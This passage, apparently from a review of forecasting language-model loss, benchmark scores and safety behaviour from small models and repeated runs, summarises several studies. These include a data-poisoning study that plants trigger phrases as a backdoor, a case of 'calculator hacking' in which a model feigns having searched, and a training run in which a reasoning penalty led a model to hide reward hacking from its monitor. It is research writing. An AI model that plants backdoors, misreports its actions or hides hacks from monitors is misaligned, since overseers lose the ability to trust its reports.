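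Other choices matter less, but some still have a large effect. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of each run cut the mean squared error on the test models by 98%, and tuning separately for each combination of model size and data cut it by 50%. Lourie and colleagues conclude that scaling laws hold even at 4M weights, where a model trains in under an hour on one GPU, so a thorough search is practical. They are more cautious about using such small models to predict an exact loss, because extrapolation compounds small errors.

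A ladder can also have the wrong shape for the question. Many developers keep the ratio of tokens to weights fixed at every size, so that $D = kN$. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that this makes the fit ill-conditioned, which means that tiny changes in the data can produce large changes in the estimates. In the extreme case where $a = b$, the two-part formula becomes

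$$\hat L = E + \frac{P + Q\,k^{-a}}{N^{a}},$$

and the runs reveal only the sum $P + Qk^{-a}$. The law may still forecast well for a target with the same ratio. It cannot reliably forecast one with a different ratio, because it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from weights and how much from text.

Ordinary error bars don't cover all of these risks, because they assume that the curve has the right form and that the errors are normally distributed. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) found, in a simulation on data resembling the Pythia models, that standard confidence intervals included the true value less often than they should when the law was extended beyond the compute range it was fitted on.

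### What one accurate forecast can show

Let $\mu$ be the average final loss that the recipe would give at the target's size, and $a_r$ the effect of the one seed that the developer used. The forecast error is then

$$L_{\text{target}} - \hat L = (\mu - \hat L) + a_r.$$

The first part is the error in the trend, and the second is seed noise. A single run gives only their sum. An error of 0.005 could mean that the trend was exactly right and the seed raised the loss by 0.005, or that the trend was 0.020 too low and the seed lowered the loss by 0.015.

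One accurate forecast is also weak evidence of how large the error would usually be. Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed around zero. If one forecast misses by 0.005, the 95% upper limit on the standard deviation of such errors is about 16 times as large, or 0.08. If three independent forecasts each miss by 1%, the limit is only about 2.9 times as large as each miss, so Marin's series is stronger evidence than any one of its results. But the three runs come from one team using related recipes. Dial says the team was reluctant to depart from the earlier designs because it would lose the evidence that they train stably. The record therefore supports forecasts for similar Marin models better than forecasts for another company's models.

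A forecast needs a stated interval before a miss can count as a failure. In the invented example, with seed noise of 0.005 in both the ladder and the target, the 95% prediction interval is ±0.077. A miss of 1%, or 0.024, lies well inside it. If the forecaster had claimed ±0.010, the same miss would be a failure. Marin's official law for the 535B run came with no interval, so readers have no agreed way to decide whether a mean error of 0.0576 was too large.

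A rival forecast shows whether the result was hard to predict. The power law without a floor missed the invented target by 0.15, so a result within 0.024 of the curve with a floor would be strong evidence for including one. If the two curves had differed by only 0.01, the same result would not have been evidence for one over the other.

Forecasters can judge an error properly when they can repeat the full-size run. Zhong (2026), in *Predictable Scaling*, repeated full-size runs of recommendation models, which rank items for users. Even the simplest method, which used the small model's result unadjusted, had an error no larger than the variation between repeated runs. This helps people choosing between designs, but it also makes it hard to show that a more elaborate method is better.

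Something similar is possible for language models below the frontier. The Delphi release includes models trained with different seeds among its held-out runs at $10^{21}$ to $10^{23}$ operations. If replicates at one of these budgets agree closely but all miss the forecast in the same direction, the trend is wrong. If they scatter around the forecast, the trend is sound and their spread directly measures seed noise.

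## Forecasting abilities and safety-relevant behaviour from small models

Developers mostly want to know what the target model will be able to do and how often it will misbehave. A good forecast of its loss is not enough to predict either, because downstream scores also depend on thresholds, the choice of metric, and later training that the small models in a ladder usually lack.

### Why scores are harder to forecast than loss

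If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability $p$, it solves the whole problem with probability $p^{10}$. That is 0.1% for $p = 0.5$, 2.8% for $p = 0.7$ and 35% for $p = 0.9$. The underlying skill improves steadily, but a forecaster who sees only the first two scores has almost no trend to extend. Something similar happens on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey et al., 2026) reports that every Delphi model trained with less than $10^{22}$ operations solved between 0.5% and 2% of the problems, while the largest solved 25.9%.

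Refusals can have thresholds too. If a model always picks the more probable of two replies, refuse or comply, it switches from refusing to complying when the probability of refusal falls from 51% to 49%.

The metric can hide a trend even when the small models have some skill. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines each step in scoring multiple-choice tests, starting with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer. On ARC-Challenge, a science exam, the correlation between this number and training computation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the probability of the right answer by the total probability of the listed options reduced that share to 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong reduced it further.

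Forecasting a larger model's score on a multiple-choice test is difficult because it requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most probable wrong one 1%. A larger model might raise these to 4% and 5%. The test would then mark the larger model wrong, even though it gives the right answer twice the probability that the small model did.

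Schaeffer and colleagues explain why scores are less regular than loss, but their correlations are for single questions. Fluctuations partly cancel in an average over a whole test, so the correlations don't show how far off a forecast of the average score would be.

Later training also complicates these forecasts, because ladders usually consist of base models, which have only learned to predict text, while assistants learn much of their refusal behaviour afterwards. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that later training often brings out latent abilities and leaves large differences between models trained with similar amounts of computation. For reasoning skills, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with a lower pretraining loss consistently did better after reinforcement learning,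 which rewards a model for good answers. But a developer can change the refusal rate by changing the safety data, without changing the pretraining loss.

### The two-step method

A common way to forecast a score is to predict a task loss first and then convert it into a score. The task loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. This loss usually changes smoothly even while the score stays near chance.

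Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, fitted the task loss with the same two-part formula, in weights and tokens, that forecasters use for ordinary loss. They then converted it into a score with an S-shaped curve,

$$\hat S(L) = g + \frac{h}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}.$$

Here $g$ is the score from guessing, $g + h$ is the highest possible score, $L_0$ is the loss at the middle of the rise, and $k$ sets how steep the rise is.

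In an invented example, the first step uses only computation $C$. Suppose the ladder's task losses fit $0.4 + 0.8\,(C/10^{18})^{-0.15}$, and the test has four options, so $g = 0.25$ and $h = 0.75$. Let $k = 10$ and $L_0 = 0.65$.

| Model | Operations | Task loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | $10^{18}$ | 1.20 | 25.3% |
| Ladder | $10^{19}$ | 0.97 | 28.0% |
| Ladder | $10^{20}$ | 0.80 | 38.6% |
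| Target | $10^{22}$ | 0.60 | 71.5% |

A forecast that used only the scores and extended the last rise, 10.6 points for ten times the computation, would give about 60% for the target. The two-step forecast is more accurate here because it accounts for the steep middle of the curve.

That steepness also magnifies mistakes. Overestimating the target's task loss by 0.03 lowers its predicted score by 5.5 points, while the same error for the smallest ladder model would change its score by less than 0.1 points. The ladder gives little information about the top of the curve. If faulty questions limited the best possible score to 90%, the target would score 65%, but the largest ladder model would score only 1.8 points lower than in the table. A developer could easily mistake that difference for noise.

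Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small "ladder" models, from 190M to 1.3B parameters, and used them to predict the scores of the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger models combined. On four of eight tasks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the predictions for both models were within 2 points of the actual scores. Across all eight tasks, the average error was 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B.

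The team made forecasting easier in two ways. It left out BoolQ and another test because their results were too noisy. It also scored each model by which full answer the model assigned the highest probability, because models can only pick an answer by its letter once they have several billion parameters. The forecasts are therefore good evidence about tests scored this way, but they may not hold for the written answers that chatbot users see.

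If every ladder model scores near the level of guessing, there is almost nothing to fit in the second step. The developers of Delphi avoided this problem by fitting that step on other developers' models. Van Adrichem and colleagues, who describe this workaround, instead make the test easier by giving the model hints of adjustable strength. For example, they show it part of a worked solution, or mix its next-token predictions with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. They then fit one S-shaped surface to the scores at every combination of model size and hint strength, and use it to predict the target model's score without hints.

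With the stronger model's help, this method predicted the largest model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points, using only Delphi models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations. That model had used 1,000 times as much computation as the largest of those used for the prediction. A standard curve fitted to the same smaller models predicted a score 13 points too low. The test was retrospective, so it is weaker evidence than a preregistered forecast.

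When van Adrichem and colleagues averaged three seeds at each size below the target, the mean error across nine forecasts from different parts of the ladder was 3.3 points. It rose to 10.2 points when they used only the original seed at each size. A ladder with one run per size can therefore give a poor forecast even when the method is sound.

### Why optimists and pessimists disagree

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports the best-known pessimistic result. It re-examined how scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study changed with pretraining loss. On 18 of them, or 39%, the score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, the score fell as models improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to fit or showed no trend.

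The trends also depended on details of the experiment. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one set of models but followed a clean curve in another, where the test had a different number of answer choices. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, which of two training datasets was better depended on the text used to measure loss. This fits a condition Lourie and colleagues stress in their 2026 work on small models, that loss is a good guide to ability only while the training data stay the same.

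However, the 39% figure is based on curve shapes, so some of the "irregular" tasks may still be predictable. The study counts a score that stays flat and then rises along an S-shaped curve as irregular, but Bhagia and colleagues fit such a curve in their second step. BoolQ scores seemed to have no trend in one set of models only because those models' losses covered too narrow a range.

*DataDecide* tested whether results from small models can predict which of two datasets will produce the better large model. Its 25 datasets make 300 pairs. Ranking the datasets by the scores of 150M-parameter models correctly predicted the better dataset for 1B-parameter models in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several model sizes did no better for the same amount of computation.

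Some of the wrong predictions may have been unavoidable. The team defined the winner by the average of three 1B runs. At the highest seed noise it reports, 2 points, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.6 points, so chance partly determines the winner when two recipes are closer than that.

On two programming tests, the small models' right-or-wrong scores were nearly useless for choosing data, but comparing the probabilities they gave to the correct answers identified the better dataset in about 80% of pairs. Using probabilities instead of right-or-wrong scores did not help on two mathematics tests.

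A more optimistic result came from Apple in December 2025. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the task loss and fitted scores directly to computation:

$$-\log S = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where they first rescale $S$ so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. They trained models of up to 17B, fitted the curve to runs with at most $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and predicted the larger ones. Over twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 points, though it reached 5.6 on GSM8K. When they compared methods on their own data, the direct fit missed by 1.5 points on average and two versions of the two-step method by 4.4 and 4.7. They argue that errors in the first step grow in the second.

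Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with average errors of over 30 points when they predicted scores directly from model and data size. The likeliest explanation is that they extrapolated much further. The OLMo 2 targets used about 80 and 200 times as much computation as the largest ladder run, while the Apple targets used at most 6.7 times as much as the largest runs in the fit. The two teams also used different formulas, and Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored within 5 points of guessing, where a direct fit works worst.

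| Study | What it measured | Step up in scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues (2025) | Whether scores follow a straight line after transforming the loss | None | 18 of 46 tasks |
| *DataDecide* | Whether small models pick the better dataset | 150M to 1B | About 80% of pairs |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Error in the predicted score | Up to 6.7 times the computation | 2.0 points on average |
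| Bhagia and colleagues | Error in the predicted score | About 80 and 200 times | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Error in the predicted GSM8K score | 1,000 times | Under 3 points with hints, 13 without |

These results are compatible because a method that predicts every score 4 points too low would still rank all the datasets correctly, while a method with errors of only 2 points could often pick the worse of two datasets that differ by 1 point. Forecasts look most accurate when they extrapolate a short distance, on tests where the small models already have some skill.

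Newer methods can also use more information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a mean error of 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves, but its method uses scores already observed during training. The method is therefore more useful for updating a forecast partway through a run than for deciding whether to start one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier work had not tested such laws on hard reasoning benchmarks, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

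A developer planning a run 100 times larger than its ladder can realistically forecast a score to within about 4 points on a familiar test with a visible trend. For a new behaviour, there is no comparable record for setting an error margin. If repeated runs of the target model would split into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, as happens with some abilities, even a perfect forecast of their average could be far from the score of the one run that the developer trains.

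### Safety properties measured on a ladder

The largest controlled scaling study of a safety property concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to give the model a hidden behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran it together. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for larger models. The hidden behaviour was to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The team tested three different numbers of poisoned documents and, for the two smaller sizes, also varied the amount of clean text. They trained 72 models in total, with three seeds for each of 24 configurations.

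A small, nearly constant number of planted documents was enough for the attack to work at every model size. The 13B models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600M models, but this did not weaken the attack. If poisoning had required a fixed percentage of the training data, attacking the 13B models would have taken over 20 times as many planted documents.

Three seeds are too few to estimate seed noise well, but the effect was so large that this hardly matters. The team counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the model's output is) by 50, and the successfully attacked models ended above 200. The seeds provide less information about how often an attack would fail, since three successes out of three are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%. If all eight combinations of model size and clean data share one failure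 rate, 24 successes out of 24 lower that limit to about 12%.

The result also limits how fast the required number of documents can grow with model size. The smallest number tested failed, and the next, 2.5 times as large, succeeded at every size. The required number could therefore have risen by up to a factor of 2.5 between 600M and 13B parameters without the experiment detecting it. If it rose by the full 2.5 times and kept growing along the same power law, a 535B model would need about three times as many documents as a 13B model, which would still be a tiny share of its training data.

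This is good reason for developers not to rely on model size for protection. It does not establish that the same attack would work on a released frontier model, because nobody has run the experiment at that size and current models are often trained on much more text per parameter than these were. In a separate test on a 6.9B model, further training on clean text slowly weakened another planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues studied only narrow behaviours, and did not test whether those planted in pretraining survive safety training. A planted tendency to take harmful actions in particular situations might require more documents, or a number that grows with model size.

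Replicated ladders for other safety properties are rare and smaller. Chang and colleagues gave the same safety training to repeated pretraining runs that *DataDecide* had released at 150M, 300M and 1B parameters. At all three sizes, models from different runs of the same recipe had noticeably different weak points. In a larger ladder with one run per size, a change in which requests get past a model's safeguards could therefore be due to the seed alone.

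*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) covers more models, but it measures the error of safety probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to flag dangerous content. Across 20 base models from five families, the lowest error a probe could reach fell as a power law in model size. Laws fitted to a family's smallest models predicted the error for the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. A miss of 0.02 matters more when the improvement is small. If the error falls from 0.10 to 0.08, the miss is as large as the improvement itself. The result helps a developer plan its monitoring, but a model that is easier to monitor may still misbehave more often.

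### Fixing behaviour rates before release

OpenAI has tested a different kind of forecast, which predicts how an already trained model will behave with real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method, deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which the team checks after release by applying the same grader to real conversations.

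The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content, such as sexual material, changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's standard tests on difficult prompts. The standard tests don't measure other kinds of misbehaviour. Across all 20 kinds, simulation was right in 84% of the cases with changes this large.

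These percentages leave out the cases where little changed, and a developer can't know in advance which those will be. For GPT-5.4, the team compared its simulation-based forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, but its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation seems good at detecting large changes but adds errors when behaviour is stable.

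The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. When the team removed that source of error, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

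The team fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but after the model's release, because the forecasts included a later update to the simulation. They were therefore not preregistered in the strict sense, but fixing them still meant that the team could not explain away the 21-fold miss.

Deployment simulation tests the finished model directly instead of extrapolating across model sizes. Seed noise therefore adds no error to the forecast, but a good result gives no information about a larger model or a second run of the same recipe. Very rare failures are also hard to find. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

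## Experiments inside one large run and repeats of its later stages

A developer can also experiment on the target run itself. A large run uses millions of documents, and the developer can decide separately how to treat each one. One run can therefore hold thousands of trials, all at the target model's size, of how training affects the model's knowledge of a document, a fact or a word. It still provides only one trial of how the whole run turns out. Repeating just the last part of the run provides more trials with less compute than repeating all of it.

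### Documents and words as experimental units

To measure how much training on a document lowers a model's loss on it, a researcher could write 2,000 similar documents, insert a random half into the training data, and compare the average loss of the two halves after training. If losses within each half have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $0.5\sqrt{2/1000}$, or 0.022, so an effect of 0.1 would be easy to see.

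Random insertion can also show what chance would produce. König and colleagues describe a privacy test by Steinke and colleagues that randomly assigns planted texts, called canaries, to the training data or to a held-out set. A tester guesses from the model's behaviour which canaries the model was trained on. If each canary had even odds of inclusion and the model kept no trace of them, the number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution. For 1,000 canaries, that means about 500 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 16, so 560 would be strong evidence of memorisation. Planting canaries can reduce the model's accuracy, by amounts ranging from negligible to 5%.

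Many researchers have to work with a run that somebody else has finished. The documents in its training data may then differ systematically from those left out, for instance because the developer removed duplicates from one set but not the other. Lesci and colleagues dealt with this by using a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in loss instead of final losses:

$$\hat\tau = (\bar y_{\text{read, after}} - \bar y_{\text{read, before}}) - (\bar y_{\text{unread, after}} - \bar y_{\text{unread, before}}).$$

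In an invented example, a model's loss on a group of documents falls from 3.00 to 2.80 while the model reads them, and its loss on unread documents falls from 2.90 to 2.85 over the same period. The estimated effect of reading is the difference between the two drops, 0.15, although the final losses differ by 0.05. This estimate assumes that the loss on both groups would have fallen equally if the model had read neither. The assumption fails if the documents the model read were harder and their loss had more room to fall.

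Lesci and colleagues used another design to study how a model treats a piece of a word differently when the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gives that piece its own token. Common pieces are more likely to get their own tokens, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of having a token with the effect of being common. But the size of the vocabulary is somewhat arbitrary. If a developer stops at 50,000 tokens, the piece ranked 50,000th gets its own token and the next one does not, although they are about equally common. Comparing pieces just above and below the cutoff therefore isolates the effect of having a token. The result may not hold for very common words, which are far from the cutoff.

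These designs estimate averages over many documents or words and can't show what training on one particular document did. Influence functions are meant to estimate that effect by calculating how a prediction would change if one document counted slightly less in training. According to König and colleagues, the assumptions behind this calculation fail for frontier models.

### Ten experiments in one run

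Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, tested how many experiments a single training run can include. They retrained a 1.5B OLMo 2 model from scratch on 210 billion tokens while running ten experiments, which together altered 1.8% of the training tokens. They also made the same data changes when training models with 179M, 546M and 2.7B parameters.

One experiment added test questions and their answers to the training data. Questions added four times raised the model's score by about 1 percentage point, and questions added 144 times raised it by 19 points. In another, mathematical word problems made up 0.09% of the training data, and the model became much better at such problems. It also improved slightly on problems with more steps than any it had trained on. A third experiment used invented facts. Every thousand training steps, a program measured the probability the model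 assigned to these facts and adjusted how often they would appear. By the end, the model correctly answered 25% of questions about them.

Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies that had used separate training runs, and all five reproduced the general pattern of results. This is some evidence that the experiments did not interfere with one another, though moderate interference could have gone unnoticed.

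Such disturbance is called interference, and it is hard to rule out because every document changes the same set of weights. Let $Y_i^{S}$ be the outcome of experiment $i$ when the run contains the set $S$ of experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \stackrel{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\} \cup T}$$

for every set $T$ of the other experiments, where the symbol means that the two outcomes have the same probability distribution. Ten experiments can be combined in 1,024 ways, so checking the definition directly would defeat the purpose of using one run.

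To check for interference between the experiments with less compute, they trained a checkpoint of the ordinary model for a few more steps, with about 1% of the text taken from one experiment, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They did this for each experiment separately and once with all of them together. To test whether the method could detect interference, they also tried it on standard benchmarks, where they expected some. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a science exam, raised the score on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. Between the ten experiments, they found only small and statistically insignificant effects, although the check was unsuitable for the one on verbatim memorisation.

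The check covers single experiments and the full set, but not the combinations in between. A few steps of intense training could also miss an interaction that builds up slowly over a run of 100,000 steps.

The experiments hardly affected the model's general performance. On 10,000 questions unrelated to them, the model scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the ordinary OLMo 2 model. Item-sampling error alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.5 points. These results should reassure developers considering experiments inside an expensive run. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise against experiments that change a large share of the data or target similar behaviours, because these are more likely to interfere.

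### Why thousands of documents are still one run

A simple model shows what a within-run experiment can measure. For document $i$ in run $r$, let $z_i$ be 1 if the model trains on the document and 0 otherwise. The outcome is

$$y_{i,r} = \mu + a_r + (\tau + d_r)\,z_i + e_{i,r}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the average effect of training on a document under this recipe, and $d_r$ is how far the effect in this run differs from that average. As before, $a_r$ is the seed's effect on the run as a whole, and $e_{i,r}$ is variation between documents.

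Subtracting the average of the untreated documents from the average of the treated ones removes $a_r$. This makes the experiment precise, but the result contains no information about $a_r$. Adding more documents brings the estimate closer to $\tau + d_r$, the effect in this run, but does not separate $\tau$ from $d_r$. For a property of the whole model, such as its overall refusal rate, there are no untreated units to compare, so the run counts as a single observation.

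The same limit applies to comparing within-run experiments across model sizes. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that planted test answers had a larger effect on larger models, and that the mathematical problems taught a usable skill only to models of 546M parameters or more. The first trend comes from four runs, one per size. The apparent threshold for mathematics depends on a single 179M run that failed to learn the skill, and a run with another seed might have learned it.

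Within-run experiments are most useful where they replace extrapolation from smaller models. The poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues stopped at 13B parameters. A frontier developer could plant a set of harmless trigger phrases in its next large run, each in a different number of documents, and measure directly how many documents a model of that size needs to learn a trigger. Learning to respond to one trigger might make the others easier to learn, but using different kinds of response across the triggers would reduce this risk.

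### Repeating the end of a run

A developer can restart a run from a late checkpoint, change the order of the remaining data, and train to the end again. Ten repeats of the last 5% use half as much compute as the full run. Because the repeats train separately after the checkpoint, they measure the effect of randomness late in training more cleanly than a series of neighbouring checkpoints does.

They cannot measure anything that happened earlier. If $h$ stands for the state of the model at the branch, the variance of the final score $y$ over complete replicates is

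$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid h]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid h)\big].$$

The first term is the variation between runs already present at the branch, and the second is the variation added by the remaining training. Repeats from one checkpoint estimate $\operatorname{Var}(y \mid h)$ for a single $h$. Suppose the final scores of repeats from a checkpoint have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but expected final scores at the branch have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds. The full standard deviation across seeds is then 2.06 points, about four times what the developer measured.

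Work on image classifiers suggests that the first term could be large. In 2020, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues introduced a test called linear mode connectivity. They trained two copies of a partly trained network with different random choices, then measured the error of networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two results, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. The barrier between the copies is

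$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \operatorname{err}\big((1-\alpha)\theta_A + \alpha\theta_B\big) - \frac{\operatorname{err}(\theta_A) + \operatorname{err}(\theta_B)}{2}.$$

A barrier near zero suggests that both copies ended up in the same region of low error. For standard image classifiers, sharing only an early part of training was enough to remove the barrier. *The Butterfly Effect* (Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) later found that a tiny change to the weights near the start of training makes otherwise identical runs diverge from each other, and that this sensitivity fades quickly.

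If large language models behave the same way, all branches of a run will end in a region that the run settled into long before they split. The small Pythia models that Fehlauer and colleagues compared diverged fastest within the first 1.4% of training. A repeat that included this period would cost almost as much as a complete run.

Which documents a model remembers depends heavily on the last part of training. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that their models almost completely forgot test answers seen only a few times. They also marked some training texts with random noise and found the marks easier to detect when the texts came later in training. Late repeats should therefore capture much of the randomness in which documents a model remembers, but they are a worse guide to broad habits that form early.

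A developer could use small models to estimate how much variation between runs is missed by repeating only the late stages. It might train five small replicates and give each four additional endings over the last 5% of training, which would take as much compute in total as six small runs. Comparing the spread of endings within each run with the spread between runs would show what share of the variance arises late, though only roughly with five runs. The developer could then scale up the spread of the large run's endings accordingly, assuming that the share is the same at the larger size.

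### Repeating fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually costs far less than pretraining, so developers can often afford to repeat all of it from one base model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (August 2026) reports measurements from such repeats. The team trained a 35B model from Alibaba's Qwen family to reason in Greek in three separate runs, each adjusting a small set of added weights. The runs differed only in the seed, which set the starting values of those weights and the order of the examples.

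| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The standard deviation of the average score across the three seeds was 4.4 points. The study puts the variation across seeds at roughly twice the item-sampling error of ±3.4 points, apparently based on the full 7.7-point range. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, as its size suggests, the standard error is 1.7 points and the standard deviation across seeds is about 2.5 times as large. With three runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so even its lower end is above the 1.7-point standard error.

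That interval assumes a normal distribution, which fits these results poorly. Two runs scored nearly the same and the third scored well below them, mostly because of its logic score. If the average weights its three subjects equally, the 20.6-point drop in logic between the first two seeds accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points that separate their averages. The weak run may be an occasional failure, but one failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 91%.

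The team had interpreted several smaller differences between training recipes as real, but it dropped five conclusions after trying different seeds. It calculated that reliably detecting its largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. One accuracy difference survived, a 6.9-point gap between recipes, which the team had estimated from 15 separately trained models.

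Other outcomes barely changed with the seed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. A developer who measured seed noise on one outcome would learn little about the noise in the others.

All three runs started from the same released base model, so the study did not vary the pretraining seed. This omission could be serious for safety behaviour. Chang and colleagues estimate that the pretraining run accounts for 32% of the variance in refusal failures and the safety-training seed for 19%. If those estimates are right, repeating only the safety training would show about 61% of the standard deviation that the two sources produce together.

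It also matters which stage a developer repeats. Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Later stages such as reinforcement learning seemed to matter less. The team was careful not to extend the finding to other model families. For a model like Gemini, a developer who repeated only the reinforcement learning would probably underestimate how much these properties vary.

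### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

A mistake in training can create an unplanned comparison. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the grading to earn a high score without doing the task properly. Developers often monitor written reasoning for signs of reward hacking, and this monitoring would be less useful if the penalty taught the model to hide them.

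Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Between the beginning and end of the run, features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. Over the same period, the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

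The 61% figure does not measure a fall in the number of openly discussed hacks. If the 26% rise reflects the total number of hacks, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80, a drop of only 10%. Most hacks would still have been visible in the model's reasoning.

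Comparing the start and end of one run is weak evidence that the penalty reduced mentions of hacking, because the model changes in many other ways as it trains. For example, it might have stopped discussing hacks because they had become routine. Google therefore looked at a comparable run with the model's thoughts hidden, presumably from whatever applied the penalty, and found that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Comparing the changes in the two runs is a difference-in-differences design with whole runs as the units, and it makes the penalty the most likely cause of the fall in mentions in the first run.

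But there was only one run of each kind, so the experiment cannot show how much the change would vary between seeds. The two runs were "comparable" rather than identical, and the control result that Cheng quotes concerns mentions of hacking, not the share of hacks that went unmentioned. These limitations weaken the evidence that the penalty caused the increase from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The episode is still valuable because few developers would deliberately risk making a production model's reasoning less informative. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes a passage from the report stating that Google avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. But the affected run was small and not part of any production model, so it doesn't show whether larger models respond more or less strongly to the same penalty. A developer could find out by deliberately applying the penalty to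 several small research models of different sizes, with a few seeds at each size and matching runs without the penalty.

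## Safety trends across released models of different sizes

Outside researchers can rarely experiment inside a frontier training run or repeat part of one, but they can test models that companies have released. They choose models of different sizes, measure a behaviour in each, and fit a trend against size or training computation. This costs little and covers sizes at which nobody has trained replicates. König and colleagues call it the observational approach, because the researcher does not control how the models were trained.

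### How the design works

The best-known version is the 2024 work on observational scaling laws by Ruan and co-authors. They summarised each model's results on many benchmarks as an ability score. In its simplest form, with one ability, the method assumes that model $j$ in family $f$, trained with $C_{f,j}$ operations, has the score

$$s_{f,j} = \alpha_f + \beta_f \log C_{f,j}.$$

An S-shaped curve, the same for every family, then converts ability into a score on the task of interest. Families can differ in how efficiently they turn computation into ability, but two equally able models should do equally well on the task. A researcher can therefore fit the curve to models from many families when no single family has enough models.

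Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied a similar idea to safety tests. They combined 14 benchmarks into one capability score for 24 base models and another for 22 chat models. In each group the score accounted for just over 70% of the variation in benchmark results, and its correlation with the logarithm of training computation was 0.96. They then checked how safety test results changed with capability.

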